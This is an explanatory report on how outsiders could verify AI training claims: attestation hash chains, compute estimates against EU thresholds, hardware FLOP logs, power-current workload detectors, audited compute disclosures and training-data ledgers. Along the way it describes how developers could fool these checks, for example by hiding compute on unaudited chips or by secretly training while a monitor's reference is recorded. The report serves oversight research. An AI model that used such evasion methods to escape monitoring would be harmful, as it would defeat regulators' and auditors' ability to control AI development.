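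Some versions of the proposal would let the guarantee processor switch the chip off. Ansari expects many states to refuse this if one country controls the switch. A verifiable record requires only a device that reports, which is easier for states to accept.

### What a matching hash leaves open

Even flawless hardware shows only which program ran. Bicakci writes that, for AI systems that score grant applications, attestation can show that the approved model processed the original application under the approved rules, but not that the score was fair. A training program could load undeclared weights or alter the data as it reads them and its hash would still match, so someone has to read the program to learn what it does.

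Aguirre and Millet claim that AICert lets a verifier confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. Later in the same article, they list detecting poisoned models and datasets as future work. The hashes would help an investigator trace a known backdoor to the data and code responsible, but they don't show whether a model has one.

PAL\*M limits how much code reviewers must read by separating fixed code from variable inputs. The training and fine-tuning routines are part of the measured virtual machine, so an expert can review them once and publish the measurement as a reference value. The developer's choices, such as the learning rate, are settings that are hashed separately. This works well when many people use the same routines, but leading developers write their own training code and change it often. Every change, even a harmless one, produces a new measurement, so the verifier needs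 a reviewer who can keep up with the changes and whom the developer trusts with the code.

The reviewer also has to decide which parts of the system to examine. PAL\*M's virtual machine contains a complete Ubuntu operating system, PyTorch and other libraries. Nobody will read all of that code for one audit, so in practice the reviewer accepts most of it on the reputation of its developers.

### Linking the trained model to the served model

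Attestation can also show whether the model that customers use is the one an auditor approved, because each signed statement contains the hashes of the models that went in and came out:

| Statement | Model in | Model out |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | – | A |
| Fine-tuning | A | B |
| Compression | B | C |
| Safety test | C | – |
| Answer to a customer | C | – |

A customer who receives an answer from C can follow the hashes back to the pretraining run. If the developer gave C another week of reinforcement learning, the weights and their hash would change, and the chain would break unless the developer produced a statement for the extra training. The chain thus helps with coverage, provided somebody has read the code at each stage. It does not reveal abandoned runs, or other models that produced training data but have no statements of their own. Finding those requires an account of what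 all the developer's chips were doing, which counters built into the hardware might help provide.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes how to attest the steps after training. A protected program receives the encrypted model, compresses it and signs a statement containing the hashes of both versions. A second protected program runs the safety tests and produces a statement linking the result to the model, the test code and the test data. The program that serves customers fetches these statements from a public log and shuts down if the hash of the model it has loaded doesn't match the one in the statements.

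Hashing a large model for every answer is slow. In the PAL\*M tests with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, producing a statement for a single inference run increased the time from 15 seconds to 43, mostly because of the hashing. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) instead hashes the weights once at startup and includes the result in the statement for every later answer. The hash covers both the base model and a small add-on trained to make it more robust, so the developer can't swap either one unnoticed. Each statement also covers the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives along with the user's input, because a different prompt can change the model's behaviour even when the weights stay the same.

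Protected mode slows serving models less than it slows training them. Asad and Grunseid measured a serving slowdown of about 1–3% with well-configured software, compared with 30–40% for standard software without their changes. The customer's own software has to check the attestation statements as they arrive, because an audit of one server doesn't cover answers that come from another.

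## Counting the compute used in training

To find runs that a developer left out of its record, a verifier needs to know how much compute the declared training used and how much the developer's chips could have supplied. Some laws also use a model's training compute to decide whether its developer has extra duties.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two floating-point numbers. A developer can estimate the total for a run from the model or from the chips, and a verifier can compare the two estimates.

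### From the model and from the chips

The estimate from the model is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in training. When the model reads a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. Calculating the gradient takes about twice as many, so each token costs roughly 6N in total.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

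6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The formula leaves out the part of the attention calculation that grows with the length of the text. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives a more detailed count of 4.06 × 10²⁵, which differs from the formula's result by only about 6%. For a mixture-of-experts model, N should include only the weights that the model uses for each token.

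The estimate from the hardware is

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that peak achieved in training. Erben and colleagues put it at between 20% and 60% for language models. At 40%, Meta's cluster would perform about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 68 days. The same amount of compute would take 90 days at 30% utilisation and 54 days at 50%.

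Suppose a developer declared these figures, but electricity bills showed that the cluster had been busy for 100 days. At the same rate, the other 32 days would allow another 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly half as much as the declared run. The developer would have to explain those extra days, and there might be an innocent explanation, such as crashes or test runs.

This comparison is useful only if the utilisation figure comes from independent evidence. Engineers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by 6N and dividing by the cluster's peak speed. If the verifier puts that figure into the hardware formula, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving 6ND. A developer who understated the number of tokens would then get the same false total from both methods. The only warning would be an unusually low utilisation, which is hard to spot because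 the normal range is wide. Erben and colleagues suggest estimating hardware use from energy consumption as a further check.

Estimates can also differ when the developer is honest. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later, which adds work that 6ND leaves out. Chips also run up to twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the verifier needs to know which the developer used. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two when some inputs are guesses, and they would treat a gap of more than tenfold as implausible. Even a twofold gap could hide a run as large as the declared one, so a rough comparison will only expose gross under-reporting.

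### What belongs in the total

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, manage its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Meta's cluster would have passed this threshold after about 18 days.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the detailed counting rules. Developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and every operation counts equally, whatever its numerical precision. They may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, a model with an estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be on either side of the threshold.

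The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on the same subject, so the Commission may have revised the text.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, set out seven principles meant to make such totals harder to manipulate:

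1. Count everything the developer spent on the way to the final system, including work that was not part of the final training run.
2. Leave out existing resources that are openly available, because their histories are often poorly documented and everyone can use them.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, so that the rules don't discourage it.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
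5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate thresholds for money and compute, because a developer can often trade one for the other. Human-written data, for example, cost a lot of money but no compute.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly.

The two approaches differ most over distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, one of its teachers. The Commission's draft counted the teacher's training, but the final guidelines do not count it.

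| Compute used for | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Counts |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Training a reward model, which scores answers in reinforcement learning | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Doesn't count | Counts |
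| Earlier training of an open model used as the starting point | Counts | Doesn't count, unless the developer recently released it |
| Safety tests | Doesn't count | Doesn't count if they only reduce risks to society |

By the 6ND formula, training a student model with 70 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens uses 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose a private teacher model the size of Llama 3.1 405B generated one trillion of those tokens. Generating text needs no gradients and takes about 2N FLOP per token, so this adds 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU threshold. Under the principles of Casper and colleagues, the teacher's own training also counts, which adds 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and brings the total to more than four times the threshold.

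Now suppose the teacher generated ten trillion tokens and the developer kept only the best tenth. The student and its training data are the same size as before, but generation now takes 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total rises to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold even under the Commission's rules. An auditor who saw only the finished dataset could not know about the discarded text, so the developer's record has to include the generation jobs.

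The guidelines don't mention rollouts, the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning. The general rule appears to cover them, since they are private text that the developer generates and uses to improve the model. A 6ND estimate based only on the tokens used for updates would leave out the compute used to generate rollouts, including any that the developer discarded.

It is less clear whether failed runs count. The Commission exempts compute that improves a model only through lessons the staff learned, and this exemption probably covers a run the developer abandoned completely. If the developer went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued from there, the training up to that checkpoint contributed to the final weights and should count. Casper and colleagues would also count the discarded training after that checkpoint, because a developer could otherwise leave a large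 part of the project out of the total.

Combining models raises a similar problem. If a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model out of ten models that each took 10²⁵ FLOP, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest contribution, 10²⁵, for practical reasons. They acknowledge that developers could use this to hide compute. Under the European Commission's rules on combined weights, the count would seem to be the sum, 10²⁶. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

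A total therefore means little unless the developer states which rules it followed. For verification, the itemised report is the most useful of the seven principles, because an auditor can use it to recalculate the total under other rules.

### Asking the cloud companies

The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on developers' own compute figures, and Ansari found that none had an independent technical way to check them. For billing, cloud companies already record which chips each customer used, for how long and how the chips were connected. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could compare these records with the developer's total. Regulators could also require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks must.

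Cloud records give only an upper limit on the compute available for training. A developer can also split work between several cloud companies or use its own data centre. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. A voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud companies to confirm a total, would avoid the legal problem but do little about a developer that wants to hide its compute use.

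Regulators could also keep a register of large clusters. A 2023 US order, since revoked, required reports of clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s. The 16,384 chips in the Llama example have a sixth of that speed, but they can do enough computation to pass the EU threshold in less than three weeks. A register meant to support the EU rule would need to include much smaller clusters.

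### FLOP logs in hardware

A developer with its own data centre could say that 80% of its chips serve customers and 20% train models, when in fact all of them are working on one large run. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a log that the hardware keeps itself. Their design uses the guarantee processor described in the previous section and places it where all data enter and leave the chip. They call this arrangement an interlock. It works as follows:

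1. The operator switches each chip off and on again to clear its memory. The interlock starts a new session with a count of zero.
2. The interlock keeps count of the chip's operations, for example with performance counters.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches its log. This lists every chip whose work could have influenced the data, with a FLOP count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new chips to its own log. If a chip is already there, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

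The separate entries prevent double counting. Say chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, A would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, the log shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a total of 3,000. A log covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes. When the finished weights leave the cluster, the interlock signs a certificate that includes the log.

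The count could still be too low if the developer brought in weights from an earlier run and described them as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne therefore want the interlock to hash all incoming data. An auditor could then confirm where the data came from, or the system could accept only data whose hash had been on record for several months. They estimate that if the hardware stopped each run at 10²⁶ FLOP and imposed a three-month wait, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP by chaining runs together.

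The log doesn't quite match the legal definition of training compute. It includes everything that could have influenced the weights, which may be more than the rules count. But it can leave out work whose results never leave a chip, such as failed attempts at generating reasoning text, even though the EU guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded.

Nobody has built such a system for large-scale training. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, but Ansari considers them the weakest option against a dishonest operator, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop secure meters, and that the new chips would then take another four years to become common enough.

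### Accounting for a whole company's compute

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed "verified compute allocation disclosures", in which a company regularly publishes what it used its computing power for and an outside auditor checks the figures. This accounting can start with existing chips. The group wants AI companies to slow down, and it sees the disclosures as a way to prove that they have. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes the procedure.

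The company starts with a database of everything its chips do. Each entry gives the type of work, who started it, the type of chip, the period and the number of chip-hours. Entries for research jobs also link to the jobs' code and data, and to any further jobs or AI agents they launched. Entries for work that runs a model include the model's name, the number of tokens and, where customers' contracts allow storage, the text itself. Entries for customers' work also record whether the company later trained on the results.

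The company then converts all chip-hours to a common unit, such as hours on an H100, and sorts the work into categories. The most important distinction is between capabilities work, which is research that makes models more capable, and other research. Capabilities work includes training, experiments with algorithms, and generating or filtering data. A project that improves both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work. People and AI systems sort the work together, and Dean and Larsen admit that a precise definition is difficult. The company also estimates how much of its hardware was idle.

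In one example of a company that isn't slowing down, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. Another 2% serves customers and also produces text that the company trains on. Safety classifiers and non-capabilities research take 4% each, and the remaining 7% is idle. If the company slowed down, the share for capabilities research might fall to 20% and the share for serving customers might rise to 51%.

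The company might publish these shares every two weeks, along with its methods, the likely error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 of its non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute in that category actually went to capabilities work, 30 draws would include at least one such project 96% of the time. Whether anyone noticed would depend on how honestly the company described it. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements carry penalties, first in the safety frameworks that California requires and later in financial reports.

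They don't think the basic version is enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Two of their main concerns are that companies could use computers outside the audit and label capabilities research as something else. They estimate that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure.

This is a forecast for a system that nobody has yet tried. If the 6% figure refers to total compute, a company with the equivalent of a million H100s could hide the work of 60,000 of them. At 40% utilisation, those chips could repeat the Llama 3.1 405B training run in less than three weeks. The disclosures would therefore be better at showing that a company had moved most of its compute away from research than at proving that it had stayed below a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP.

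They also cover a company over a period, whereas the EU threshold applies to a single model. To get a total for one model, the auditor would have to follow the links in the database and add up the compute used by every job that contributed to that model. Those jobs include generating rollouts, which the scheme classes as internal use of a model rather than training.

### Measuring the current

An auditor who reads a database also needs a way to check that the chips did the recorded work. One source of evidence is the electric current a chip draws, which a sensor can measure from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 models during training and use. They then built a classifier to distinguish training from use. Such a classifier needs examples of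 training, and a developer might train in a way that doesn't resemble them.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried the opposite approach, training a detector only on recordings of permitted work and treating everything else as suspicious. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200. The permitted work was idling and two stages of running a language model, reading the prompt and writing the answer. The detector scored five-second windows by how unusual they looked and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows scored too high.

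The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, Kimpson hid 188 short episodes of training among periods of ordinary use. The monitor found all of them, typically within three seconds of the first training step, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Those 8.8 hours included less than half an hour of model use, and the chip was idle for the rest. The false alarm rate in a busy data centre could therefore be much higher. Even at one alarm every 8.8 hours per chip, 100,000 chips would set off about 11,000 alarms an hour, so inspectors would need an automatic way to deal with most of them. An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared. Ordinary computing unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm almost all the time, which is the correct result if the operator has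 promised to run only declared work.

The method depends on the reference recording, which the operator's own chip produces. If inspectors accidentally leave out a permitted activity, they will usually find out, because the monitor raises alarms whenever the chip does it. For example, a monitor whose reference recording included no idle time was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can treat later training as permitted and raise no alarm, so inspectors see no sign of a fault.

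Inspectors would therefore have to control the recording session. Kimpson also recommends recording on several days, because with a reference from a single session, the monitor flagged 29% of the same permitted work on other days. Another precaution is to run known training on the chip from time to time and check whether the monitor reacts. These tests have to resemble the training an operator might hide, since a faulty monitor can still catch obvious training.

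The experiment used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, and the disguises were not designed to beat this detector. A company that serves many models would need reference recordings for all its permitted work. The sensor also doesn't count FLOP. If the method works at scale, it could support a claim that certain chips only served customers, which would leave fewer chips for the auditor to examine in detail.

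### Confirming that a run did not start

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research runs would continue. An outsider can't confirm the delay from the record of a particular run, because the claim is that the pretraining run did not take place during that time. The evidence has to cover all the chips that could have been used for it.

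Anthropic would first need to define the claim precisely. It could define "pretraining the next model" as any run above a stated number of FLOP, whether the run starts from random weights or from an existing model. Without such a threshold, an auditor couldn't distinguish an early start on pretraining from a large experiment.

The auditor would then need a list of all the chips that Anthropic owned or rented during the six weeks. Cloud companies could confirm which chips they rented to Anthropic. The workload log would have to account for the hours on all the listed chips, and the auditor could test the log by comparing it with power and network records and by replaying a few of the jobs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, similarly argues that rules requiring approval before training are hard to enforce if some chips are outside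 the audit.

The smaller the error in the accounts, the more convincing the result would be. Suppose a company has the equivalent of a million H100s running at 40% utilisation, and its planned run needs 10²⁷ FLOP. (These are round numbers, not estimates for Anthropic.) If it started at full scale, using half of its chips, it could do 7.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six weeks, or most of the run. Accounts with a 6% error would easily reveal that. But they could miss a slower start on 6% of the chips, which could do 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the same time, or about 9% of the run.

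Anthropic could also prove that the new run did not start before a certain date. If the seed for the starting weights includes a random number that a public service first releases in January, nobody could have calculated those weights in December. A verifier would still have to check that the finished model came from those weights, for instance by replaying parts of the run. This proof would not rule out an earlier run with a different seed that supplied synthetic data or useful lessons.

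The word "delayed" also implies that Anthropic had planned to start sooner. According to Erben and colleagues, developers usually run their scaling experiments two to six weeks before a large run and settle the final configuration and hardware in the last two weeks. Dated plans and chip reservations from the autumn would therefore be good evidence of that plan. If Anthropic gave an auditor a hash of the schedule at the time, the hash would confirm the date. EU law requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, so a regulator might already have a document of this kind. Outsiders' access to any of this would depend on Anthropic's consent or on audit and access laws.

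Even a confirmed delay might not slow progress by much. Lifland warns that if researchers keep improving their methods while a training run is on hold, the improvements accumulate and can produce a sudden jump when the run goes ahead. To check for this, an auditor would have to look at the amount of compute used for research during the delay as well as at the delayed run.

### Content and better algorithms

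A FLOP total does not show what the model learned. If Meta had replaced a trillion tokens of web pages with a trillion tokens on virology or computer intrusion, Llama 3.1 405B would still have used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the chips would probably have drawn current in much the same pattern. A regulator who wants to know whether a model was trained on dangerous or private material needs a record of the data.

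The total also doesn't show how well the developer used its compute. If a better training method halves the compute needed for a given level of ability, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP produces a model that would previously have taken 2 × 10²⁵, but the recorded total is still 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues suggest checking declared totals by estimating compute from a model's test scores. Because those scores also depend on the training method, a developer with unusually good algorithms would appear to have used more compute than it did.

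Models can also become more capable after training by spending more compute on reasoning before they answer, which a training total doesn't include. Partly for these reasons, Erben and colleagues recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer examination, rather than as a measure of what any one model can do. The threshold would then have to change regularly, because the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, according to figures Ansari cites. The European Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

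## Records of the training data

A regulator may ask whether a developer trained a model on private medical files, or an author may ask the same about a particular book. To answer, the developer needs a record that links individual documents to weight updates.

### From a web page to a weight update

A developer's crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, might save a copy of a page that explains how water flows through a pipe. Other programs then strip out menus and advertisements and discard spam and near-duplicates.

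The developer then decides how much of each kind of text to use. If maths and science should make up 1% of a 10-trillion-token run, and the developer has only 25 billion tokens of it, the run will use each of those documents four times on average. A tokenizer splits each document into tokens, and packing software cuts and joins documents to fill sequences of a fixed length. The training code groups these sequences into batches and updates the weights after each batch.

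| Stage | What the log should hold |
|---|---|
| Collection | Web address, date, hash of the raw file, licence or terms of use on that date; for customers' data, the account's consent setting |
| Filtering | Version of the filter code, the decision on each document and the reason, hashes of the text before and after each change |
| Mixing | Share of each source, number of repeats, seed for the random sampling |
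| Tokenising | Hash of the tokenizer, the documents in each sequence and where each one starts and ends |
| Batch | Step number, sequences in the batch, commitments to the weights before and after |

An auditor who has only the original page needs the pairs of hashes from the filtering stage to find it in the later logs, because deleting even a single menu changes the page's hash. The auditor can also use the pairs to check the filtering by picking documents at random, running the filter code on them and comparing the results with the log. This check runs on ordinary processors and doesn't need a training cluster.

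Training combines the effects of all the pages in a batch. A page of 1,000 tokens in a batch of 4 million tokens contributes one four-thousandth of the average gradient, and nobody can reliably reconstruct the list of training pages from the finished weights.

Storage is not a serious obstacle. At 1,000 tokens per document, the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B would make up 15.6 billion documents. A 32-byte hash for each would take up about 500 gigabytes, less than one full checkpoint of the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example.

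The entries for origin and licence are the hardest to check. A hash identifies the exact text of a book, but a developer could have copied the book illegally and recorded it as bought. An auditor needs evidence from someone other than the developer, such as a signed receipt from the publisher that contains the same hash.

### The ledger and its gaps

The hash-linked ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, mentioned earlier, covers the last stage of this journey. Its designers wanted to help people who sell data to show how much a buyer's model gained from it. It works as follows:

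1. Before training, the developer calculates a Merkle root from the list of document IDs and commits to the starting weights. Call this commitment C₀.
2. After each step, or at chosen checkpoints, the developer adds an entry with the step number, the IDs of the documents in the batch, some test results and a commitment to the new weights.
3. Each entry goes into a chain of hashes, with h₀ = C₀ and hₜ = H(hₜ₋₁, entryₜ).
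4. At the end, the developer produces a short fingerprint of the run: the dataset root, the commitments to the first and last weights, the number of entries and the last hash in the chain.

An auditor recalculates the root from the IDs and the chain from the entries. The auditor also confirms that the first and last weights are as expected and that the test results agree with the entries.

These checks don't cover the arithmetic, so an auditor would still need zero-knowledge proofs or random replay to detect invented entries.

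The root covers the documents' IDs but not their text. If an ID is only a label, such as "page-1041", the developer can change the document's text without changing the root. Using each document's hash as its ID would fix this.

Different data can sometimes yield nearly the same update, so a log needs commitments that the developer made during the run. The developer could, for example, send the latest hash in the chain to a regulator every day. Any later rewrite of the log would then have to match every hash already sent.

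The prototype is a simple statistical model that learned from only 12 examples in each of three subjects. The hashing should scale without much trouble, but large developers would find it harder to keep IDs attached to documents through every stage of filtering, splitting and packing.

### Manifests, bills of materials and public audits

Current practice uses signed manifests, which are much simpler than a ledger. A signed manifest lists a model's or dataset's files with their hashes and carries the publisher's digital signature. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. Anyone who downloads the files can check who published them and that nobody has altered them since they were signed. However, the publisher can sign a model regardless of how it was trained.

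An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, including the datasets, earlier models, software and licences. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for listing software components, now have fields for models and datasets. The developer usually fills in these fields, and neither format checks the entries. AIBoMGen, the prototype described earlier, fills in some fields automatically and adds hashes.

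Independent researchers can check such descriptions when the data are public. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, led by Shayne Longpre, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their sources. It found that licence information on popular hosting sites was missing more than 70% of the time and that error rates were above 50%. A developer could therefore copy a wrong licence into its bill of materials in good faith, and the document's signature would still be valid.

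Audits can also find harmful content that the publisher missed. In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory examined LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of captioned images, and confirmed that it linked to more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the list and released a cleaned version in 2024. Outsiders can't audit the private training data of most leading models this way.

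### What European and Californian law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for what it must contain. The template is six pages long. According to Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, it has sections on:

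- the developer, the model and the kinds of data, such as text or images
- the sources, divided into public datasets, private datasets, material from the web, users' data, synthetic data and anything else
- how the developer respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content

Developers must also list the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. According to another law firm, Slaughter and May, they can say less about licensed data and must publish the summary on their own website and wherever they distribute the model. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones.

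Compliance started slowly. An exhaustive search by Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. Many major developers had released updated models by then, but none of them had published a summary. The Commission could not penalise anyone until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

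California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that developers released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 and made available to Californians. Developers must post a high-level summary of their datasets, which includes:

- the sources or owners of the data, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- the number and types of data points, for which a rough range is enough
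- whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information
- how the developer cleaned or changed the data
- when the developer collected the data and first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own and names no agency to enforce it. State prosecutors would probably have to rely on California's general law against unfair business practices.

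Both laws require descriptions of the training data, but not hashes, batch logs or any commitment during training. A reader can therefore judge whether a summary is clear and complete, but not whether it is true. Blankvoort and colleagues grade summaries on 242 points, and a developer that left out a dataset could still score well on most of them. The EU can demand documents from a developer it suspects, and prosecutors can act on a false public statement. But a customer can't tell whether a particular conversation was used in training from a summary that lists only "user data: yes".

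### Showing that a document was used

An inclusion claim says that a document was part of the training. A seller of data might want to prove this to get paid. With a good ledger, the developer reveals the document, shows that it belongs to the committed dataset and points to the steps that used it. The verifier replays one of those steps, since a developer can commit to a document without training on it. A single example is enough to prove the claim, so the rest of the ledger can stay private.

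Showing that a source was used in training does not show how much it influenced the model. The most direct way to measure influence is to train the model again without the source and compare the results, but this takes far too much computation for a large model. Influence functions need less computation because they estimate the effect from gradients. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* compared the two methods on its tiny model. The estimates ranked the sources in almost the reverse order of the measured effects, with an average rank correlation of −0.93. The test was too small to show that influence functions are unreliable in general, but it is a reason not to settle a dispute with them alone.

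### Showing that a document was not used

A claim that certain data was excluded from training covers everything the model trained on, so one page missing from the record can make the claim false. *Training Witnesses* supports exclusion queries only where the developer also opens its training data.

A developer can prove that a committed list contains no exact copy of a document without revealing the list. The developer sorts the hashes of the listed documents before building the Merkle tree. Suppose the sorted hashes are 12, 41, 63 and 90, and the document being checked has the hash 57. The developer reveals 41 and 63 and shows that they are neighbours in the tree. If the list is in order, 57 can't be anywhere in it. A trusted program or a zero-knowledge proof would have to confirm the order, because a developer could otherwise hide 57 at the end.

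Exact matching is a poor definition of sameness, however. One extra comma changes the hash. A common alternative counts the short runs of words that two texts share. Compare these sentences:

- the force stays smooth while the speed grows without limit
- the speed grows without limit while the force stays smooth

Each text contains eight runs of three words, and five of these appear in both. There are 11 different runs, so the overlap is 5/11, or 45%. An auditor could, for example, treat any overlap above 40% as a match. But a German translation would share no runs with the original, and a careful paraphrase might share very few.

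Language models can turn a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and an auditor can search for texts with similar lists. This can find paraphrases and translations, but also many texts that aren't copies and only share a subject. If the search wrongly matches one document in a million, a collection of 10 billion documents will produce 10,000 false matches for someone to read. Requiring closer similarity reduces this number but misses more disguised copies. An auditor can't determine from similarity alone whether two texts contain the same idea, so the parties have to agree on what counts as the same idea before the search begins.

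Some exclusion claims are easier to check when restated as claims that a developer used only data from a known list. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) proposed a public trust that would collect web data and license them to AI companies, which would have to show that they had trained only on the trust's data. An auditor could then compare randomly chosen training batches with a list of those data, and anyone could search the list for a particular document. The check still depends on the records covering every training run, because the developer could use other data in an unrecorded run.

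### Data written by other models

In 2023, Chan and colleagues saw model-generated data as a problem for the data trust they proposed, because developers would need less human writing. Such data also complicate every claim that something was excluded from training. Suppose a developer trains model A on a confidential report, uses A to write a million practice questions, and trains model B on those questions. B may learn facts from the report, but a search of B's training data for the report's text would find nothing. Models can also pass on traits to other models through text that never mentions those traits.

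The log needs more detail for synthetic data than for a web page. It should record the hash of the model that generated the text, the prompt, the sampling settings and seed, and the rule for choosing which outputs to keep. An auditor can then regenerate a few of the texts with the same model and compare them with the originals. The log should also identify any model that filtered or graded the data, since filtering and grading also affect what the new model learns.

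Each of these models needs its own training record. If every model learned from the output of three others, going back three generations would involve 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 earlier models. Real family trees overlap, so the number would usually be smaller, but the search soon reaches a model from another company or one whose developer kept no log. Web pages are even harder to trace, because a crawler collects model-written text without any sign of who or what wrote it. A developer can therefore make a firm exclusion claim only about the part of the tree that it has recorded.

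### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A disagreement over OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem shows how these records would work in practice. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds from a smooth start. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that they can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, had been pursuing the same approach and had put their unpublished drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

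According to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, the pair obtained a result for the simpler Euler equations on 15 August. After hearing a rumour about a breakthrough, OpenAI put its agents to work on 1 September, and they found the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on the Codex sessions and says there was no answer. Buckmaster has not accused anyone of using the data but has called for an independent investigation.

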